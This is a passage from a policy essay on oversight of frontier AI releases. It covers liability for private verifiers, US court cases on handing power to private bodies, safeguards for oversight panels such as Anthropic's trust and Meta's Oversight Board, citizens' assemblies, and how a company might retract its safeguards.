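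This could happen with AI. Suppose, in the invented example, that Congress made the auditor liable for half the harm from any disaster, and the auditor had the money to pay. Its *a* would rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and its limit would fall from 5% to 0.1%. It would then block as many useful models as the regulator does, and hardly anyone would know that it had.

Reviewers can also avoid liability by refusing to take part, as rating agencies did in 2010. That July, Congress removed an exemption that had shielded the agencies from liability as experts when a bond issuer used their ratings in official offering documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers use their ratings in these documents. The rules required ratings in the documents for some bonds, including those backed by car loans, so parts of the bond market froze. Within days, the Securities and Exchange Commission told Ford's finance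 company that it could leave the ratings out, and it later extended this relief indefinitely.

Stricter supervision alone can have a similar result. After the PIP scandal, the EU tightened its rules for certifiers of medical devices and required each one to reapply for approval. So few had qualified by 2023 that the EU postponed its deadlines by several years, partly to keep hospitals from losing devices they relied on. A law that required verification of every frontier model before release could have the same effect if nobody was willing to be a verifier.

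These examples are good arguments against holding reviewers liable for every bad outcome, but much weaker arguments against holding them liable for breaking a clear duty. In *Berkovitz*, the court drew roughly this line for governments. An official who knows that the law requires a test result can avoid liability by asking for the result, without blocking anything that passes. Similarly, the French rulings against TÜV Rheinland required the certifier to react to evidence in the accounts, not to guarantee the implants. A certifier that fears such a ruling has reason to compare the invoices with the production figures, but little reason to reject an honest manufacturer.

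Legislators can also separate compensating victims from punishing the verifier. In 1986, when lawsuits were driving American vaccine makers out of the market, Congress created a programme, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays people with certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. Developers of frontier models could pay into a similar fund, which would compensate victims even if the verifier was careful or had gone bankrupt. The verifier could then face a penalty within its means for breaching its duties, and lose its licence for serious breaches. Such a fund could not fully cover the harm from a pandemic, but it would cover far more than a lawsuit against a small testing company.

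Damages and compensation funds do little about wrongful blocks, because the people who lose from them rarely know it. A legislature could instead require the body to record, whenever it blocks a model, what danger it expects and how likely it thinks that danger is. A year later, independent testers could compare those predictions with what happened after competitors released models of similar ability. If nobody had used those models for the predicted attacks, the body would have to explain why its block was still justified. The comparison wouldn't be conclusive, since a 1% risk usually doesn't materialise. But over a dozen decisions, it would give the legislature some evidence of whether the body was consistently too cautious.

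## Whether private decision-makers can be held in check

Damages and lost licences restrain a private overseer only after it has made a mistake. It would be better if someone could overrule a bad decision before it did much harm. American courts have spent ninety years working out when a private body needs a public authority above it with that power, because Congress has repeatedly given public work to private organisations.

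### When government hands power to private bodies

In 1935 Congress let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that would bind every other mine, so a smaller producer could lose money under terms its competitors had written. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). Congress then changed the law so that boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or modify. The Court accepted that version in 1940 because the boards were subordinate to the commission.

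The same problem could arise if the largest AI developers ran an industry standards body whose rules bound their smaller rivals. Under the coal cases, a federal agency would need the power to change those rules.

*Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) concerned the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. The statute called the board a private corporation, but both sides agreed that it counted as part of the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appointed the board's members and could overrule its rules and penalties, but could dismiss members only for good cause. The Court assumed that the president could dismiss the SEC's commissioners only for cause. It held by five votes to four that these two layers of protection left the president unable to answer for the board's work, and it struck down the board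 members' protection from dismissal by the SEC. The SEC's power to overrule the board was not enough, because the Court did not regard control over a body's decisions as a substitute for the power to dismiss its members.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024) concerned when the public authority must review a private body's decision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers, was using a fast-track procedure to try to expel a small brokerage firm. The firm could appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the expulsion would take effect first and might put it out of business before the SEC heard the appeal. The federal appeals court in Washington found that the firm would probably win its argument that this was unconstitutional. It barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision,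 but let FINRA's own hearing continue. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion, so it did not settle whether FINRA may impose lesser penalties without prior review.

The Supreme Court was more lenient in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission uses a private company to estimate how much telephone carriers must pay into a fund for affordable service. The Court upheld the arrangement because the commission appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its estimates and sets the final rate. Challengers complained that the commission rubber-stamped the company's figures, but the Court considered it enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

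The common requirement is that a public authority must be able to review and overrule the private body's decision. If the decision could destroy a business, *Alpine* suggests that the review must happen before the decision takes effect. The requirement is easy to meet without real scrutiny. An agency with three AI specialists might approve everything it received from a verifier with three hundred, and the arrangement would still be lawful under *Consumers' Research*.

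European law has a similar rule. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the European coal and steel authority could let private bodies carry out narrowly defined tasks under its supervision, but could not give them wide discretion.

### The dispute over horse racing

American courts now disagree about how much supervision a private body needs when it both proposes and enforces rules. In 2020 Congress authorised a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules, but at first it could check only whether they were consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy.

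The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled in 2022 that this made the private body superior to the agency. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or modify the rules. Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accepted that this fixed the problem with the rules, but held that the Authority's enforcement powers were still unconstitutional. The Authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and go to court without the FTC's permission.

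The FTC can reverse a penalty, but the penalty normally applies during the appeal, and the Fifth Circuit thought that a trainer under investigation might settle before the FTC saw the case. The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same powers in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to make the Authority ask permission before it acted, and that penalties were open to public review. The challengers had attacked the whole statute, so they also had to show that it could never operate lawfully.

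Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to decide, and the Congressional Research Service reported that their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) describes the Authority as assisting the FTC with enforcement, while the Fifth Circuit thinks the Authority is in charge of enforcement.

The FRONTIER Act would probably survive under either court's approach, since only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators face more legal risk because they could collect fines. Congress could reduce that risk by copying the SEC's powers over FINRA. According to *Off to the Races* (2026), an account of the dispute by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the Fifth Circuit noted that the SEC can enforce the rules itself, deregister FINRA and remove its directors, but the FTC has none of these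 powers over the Authority. An agency with all three powers could also act when a verifier was too lenient, which it could not do with only the right to reverse penalties.

### Why a company's own overseer falls outside the test

These cases concern power that the government gave to private parties. A company doesn't need public power to keep its own product off the market. When Anthropic lets trustees elect directors, it gives away part of its own authority, so the Constitution does not require that a government agency be able to overrule them.

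Courts sometimes treat a nominally private body as part of the government. In 1995, the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak this way because Congress had created it to serve public objectives and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. Neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor Meta's Oversight Board meets any of these conditions. But if Congress ordered every developer to obey a private panel, the panel's power would come from the statute and the test would apply.

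A company's overseer can therefore block a model without giving reasons or hearing from anyone, and there may be no public official who can reverse the decision. It can also approve a dangerous model, and no official has to review that decision. Contract, company and securities law still apply, but they mainly protect the company and its investors.

Antitrust law also limits what rival developers can do through a joint panel. In the 1930s a guild of American dress designers ran its own tribunals and organised boycotts of shops that sold copied designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, partly because the guild had set itself up as an "extra-governmental agency". A joint AI panel that blocked its members' models, or punished those who dealt with outsiders, might need an exemption from Congress, which could attach conditions.

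Ball relies on competition instead, since a developer that disliked one private body could choose another or stay out of the system. This choice stops a private body from tyrannizing developers, but it doesn't address the concerns of people who fear a dangerous release.

### Eight safeguards and their costs

Since the Constitution doesn't restrain these bodies, their founders have to write the restraints themselves. The first is to have outsiders, such as a court, a scientific academy or a group of public officials, appoint the members. This prevents a company from filling the panel with friends, but the outsiders may know little about AI or have political aims of their own. If Congress creates the panel and federal officials have permanent power to appoint most of its governing board, courts may also treat it as part of the government.

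Fixed terms, with removal only for cause, protect members who make an unwelcome decision. Staggering the terms also helps, because on a panel of five with one seat falling vacant each year, a hostile appointer would need three years to gain a majority. A single long term is better than several short ones because a member who can't be reappointed has no reason to seek favour, though it also keeps a lazy or mediocre member in place for years. Protection from removal is easier to give to a private panel than to a public one, since *Free Enterprise Fund* and *Trump v. Slaughter* restrict it for people who exercise federal executive power.

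Secured funding prevents a company from cutting off money to a panel that criticizes it. But an endowment can run out, and the company regains its influence when the panel has to ask for more. A compulsory levy on all large developers would avoid this, as fees on listed companies do for the audit board. A panel that can't lose its funding can also waste it, so someone outside the panel should approve or at least audit the budget.

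A written remit keeps a panel from blocking a model because its members dislike the company's politics or the model's opinions. It can also prevent the panel from dealing with a danger nobody foresaw. A panel told to consider biological and cyber risks might have no authority over a model that evades its developer's control. The founders could allow the remit to be extended, but the panel should need someone else's agreement to extend its own powers.

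A panel that publishes the reasons for its decisions will find it harder to treat two similar models differently. But reasons take time to write, and the most persuasive evidence may be a working method of attack, which could help attackers if published. The panel can put such details in a confidential annex for whoever hears the appeal. If nobody outside the panel could see this evidence, members could hide weak arguments behind a claim of secrecy.

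Without a deadline, a panel could block a model by never deciding, and the developer would have no decision to appeal. But a deadline may force the panel to judge before testing is complete, and a developer could use up the time by handing over its data late. The time limit should therefore start only when the panel has what it asked for. The rules must also state what happens if the panel misses the deadline. In the United States, companies planning a large merger can usually go ahead after 30 days if the authorities haven't objected or asked for more information, whereas a drug company must wait for approval. Requiring approval is safer for a model that anyone could download and nobody could recall, though it gives a slow panel more power over the release.

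An appeal to a public body gives someone with a democratic mandate the last word over the panel. But it takes time, exposes decisions to political pressure again, and may not help the person who brings it. FBT Gibbons describes how a horse trainer accused of a doping violation can go to arbitration, then an administrative judge, perhaps the FTC, and finally a federal court. Suspensions and fines can stay in force throughout. Critics say the arbitration gives trainers little chance to obtain evidence, even though they can be guilty without knowing the horse had received the drug.

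If a panel's authority expires unless renewed, someone has to reconsider the panel after a few years. Congress set such a limit on the law providing for independent counsels, prosecutors whom judges appointed to investigate senior officials and whom the attorney general could remove only for good cause. Congress passed the law in 1978, let it lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire in 1999, when both parties had come to think that these prosecutors had too little restraint. But a panel that needs renewal may avoid offending whoever grants it. If the company decides on renewal, it can easily get rid of the panel by letting its authority expire.

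In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos proposed a list with the same safeguards on tenure, funding and published reasons, and added worldwide membership. They also called for a defined remit that can adapt to new problems, a duty to act, and a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with the company responding publicly to both. The duty to act would serve part of the purpose of a deadline.

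The list includes no appeal to a public body and no expiry date. It would also have overseers control their own membership, which keeps the company from packing the panel but lets members choose successors who think like them. The list protects a panel well against the company, but it does less for a developer or a member of the public who thinks the panel itself is wrong.

### Could a citizens' assembly supply a mandate?

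None of the eight safeguards gives ordinary people a direct say in how much risk to accept, but a citizens' assembly might. Its members, a small group usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population, hear from experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Robert Dahl, the critic of guardianship, favoured assemblies of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens to advise on difficult policies.

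In November 2025 the EPFL AI Center, part of a Swiss technical university, brought 40 people together in French-speaking Switzerland to discuss AI. It organised the assembly with the University of Geneva and an association called Demoscan. The Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the participants produced 20 proposals and that the organisers also surveyed 734 residents. Participants used AI a great deal but worried about cyberattacks, deepfakes and privacy, according to the Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. The proposals bound neither the Swiss authorities nor any developer, because a university can't give them legal force.

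The assembly is also too small to measure public opinion precisely. If the region split evenly on a question, a random group of 40 could easily have anywhere from 35% to 65% of its members on one side. For a random sample of 734, the range would be about 46% to 54%. The larger survey is therefore the better guide to what the public already thinks. The assembly is useful for showing what people might conclude after hearing the arguments.

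A German citizens' assembly was more closely connected to elected politicians. Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot* describes how citizens in North Rhine-Westphalia presented recommendations on AI in public services to the state parliament. All members of parliament were to debate them before a committee considered them. This procedure requires politicians to discuss the recommendations but not to adopt them.

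Some theorists think an assembly should do no more than that. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that people who weren't in an assembly can't be expected to defer blindly to those who were. Ireland avoided this problem when it reconsidered its constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended change in 2017, and voters decided in a referendum the following year.

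A citizens' assembly on AI could advise a legislature on the highest acceptable risk of a catastrophe, or help choose members of a panel. It would be a poor way to review each model, because its members would need weeks to learn what the tests meant. A company could also hold its own assembly, but the result would give the company little authority if it had chosen the questions and the experts.

### How three kinds of body compare

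| Safeguard | Anthropic's trust | Meta's Oversight Board | Verifier under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment by outsiders | No: trustees choose successors in consultation with the company | No: the board chooses new members, though the company helped choose the first | Government licenses the firm, which chooses its own staff |
| Fixed terms, removal only for cause | Terms of one year | Terms of three years, with no removal for unwelcome rulings | Government can revoke the firm's licence on listed grounds |
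| Secured funding | No endowment announced | Yes, through an irrevocable trust | No: it depends on clients |
| Written remit | Yes, but the full trust agreement is unpublished | Yes, in a public charter | Yes, in the statute and an approved plan |
| Published reasons | A yearly commentary | Yes, for its decisions on posts | It reports imminent dangers to the government |
| Deadline for decisions | None announced | Normally 90 days | 72 hours to report an imminent danger |
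| Appeal to a public body | No | No | Only the Secretary can suspend a model, and courts can review a final order |
| Expiry unless renewed | No fixed date | No fixed date | Continued work depends on keeping the licence |

The Oversight Board is the best protected from the company it oversees, but it has power only over individual posts. The verifier is the easiest for the public to control but the most dependent on paying customers. A new body could have the board's endowment, terms of office and published reasons, and answer to a public authority as the verifier does. The trust lacks several protections its trustees would need in a serious dispute with Anthropic, and outsiders would have no public appeal if the trustees were at fault.

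### A blocked release, step by step

Suppose Congress lets a licensed private panel block frontier models, subject to appeal to a regulator. The panel tests a new model and finds that its safeguards against biological misuse fail too often. The developer appeals, saying the panel counted vague answers as dangerous. The regulator has 30 days to decide.

| Day | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
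| 0 | The panel blocks the release and gives written reasons | The regulator can suspend the block |
| 5 | The developer appeals and hands over its own test results | Nobody, because the statute gives it a right to appeal |
| 5 to 35 | The regulator examines both sets of results | A court, if the regulator breaks the statute |
| 35 | The regulator confirms or lifts the block | A court, if someone with a right to sue challenges the decision |
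| Later | A court rules | A higher court, or Congress by changing the statute |

The block takes effect on day 0, before any official has approved it, so the Fifth Circuit might object even though an appeal follows. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring an official to sign the block before it binds the developer. The official could sign within hours, and would then share responsibility for the decision. A hurried signature may mean little, so the 30-day review still matters.

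How thoroughly the regulator reviews the case is just as important. If the regulator can reverse the panel only for an obvious error, the panel's way of counting vague answers will usually stand. If it reviews the case from scratch, it needs its own biologists and enough time to repeat the main tests. One workable compromise is for the regulator to regrade the disputed answers and accept the rest of the panel's work unless the developer shows a specific fault.

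The regulator might also let day 35 pass without making a decision. If the block lapsed, an official who wanted to please the developer could release the model by doing nothing. If the block continued, the private panel's decision would become permanent by default. The statute could keep the block in place for one more week, require the head of the agency to decide personally, and let the developer ask a court to enforce that duty.

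A wrongful release is harder to challenge than a wrongful block. The developer can go to court if the regulator confirms the block, but if the regulator lifts it, the people most at risk may have no way to sue, because American federal courts generally require a concrete injury or an imminent threat of one. Congress could give state attorneys general a right to challenge the release and let the panel send its objections to a congressional committee.

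The president can dismiss the regulator's head but can't dismiss judges for their rulings. Congress can change the statute, usually with the president's agreement, and voters elect both. Those voters must obey the courts and the statute, so the chain has no final overseer. People abroad are still not part of it.

If the developer had instead created the panel through its own charter, it couldn't appeal the panel's decision to the regulator. The regulator might have separate powers over the model, but it would have no authority over that decision. If managers obeyed the panel, a mistaken block could last until the panel reversed it. If they refused, someone with a right to enforce the charter would have to sue. The panel would ultimately answer to whoever could amend the charter.

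### Can the company take the safeguards back?

A company that writes its own safeguards can usually remove them with the consent of its directors and shareholders. It can also make them useless without removing them, by withholding information from the panel or moving its most dangerous work to a subsidiary outside the panel's remit. Critics can point to Anthropic, which retreated in February 2026 from its promise to hold back models.

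The best answer is to give someone outside the company, before a dispute begins, the right to enforce the safeguards. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California does this to some extent, but the attorneys general had leverage only because OpenAI began as a charity, and they can agree to weaker terms later. For other developers, Congress could offer protection from some lawsuits, as Ball proposes for certified companies. In return, the developer would register its panel's charter with a regulator and agree not to amend it without the regulator's consent.

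Amendments could also require a year's notice, during which the panel would publish its opinion of the change. Any model already under review would stay under the old rules. A company could still dismantle its panel if it waited out the notice period and the regulator agreed, but it could not rush through a change to launch one profitable model, when the temptation to do so is likely to be greatest.

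If courts then decided that the panel was exercising public power, the regulator would need authority to review the panel's decisions as well as its charter. Congress could also repeal the whole arrangement, but only by a recorded vote or an Act that the president signed. American voters could remove the people responsible for the repeal, but they can't remove the directors of a company that changes its charter.
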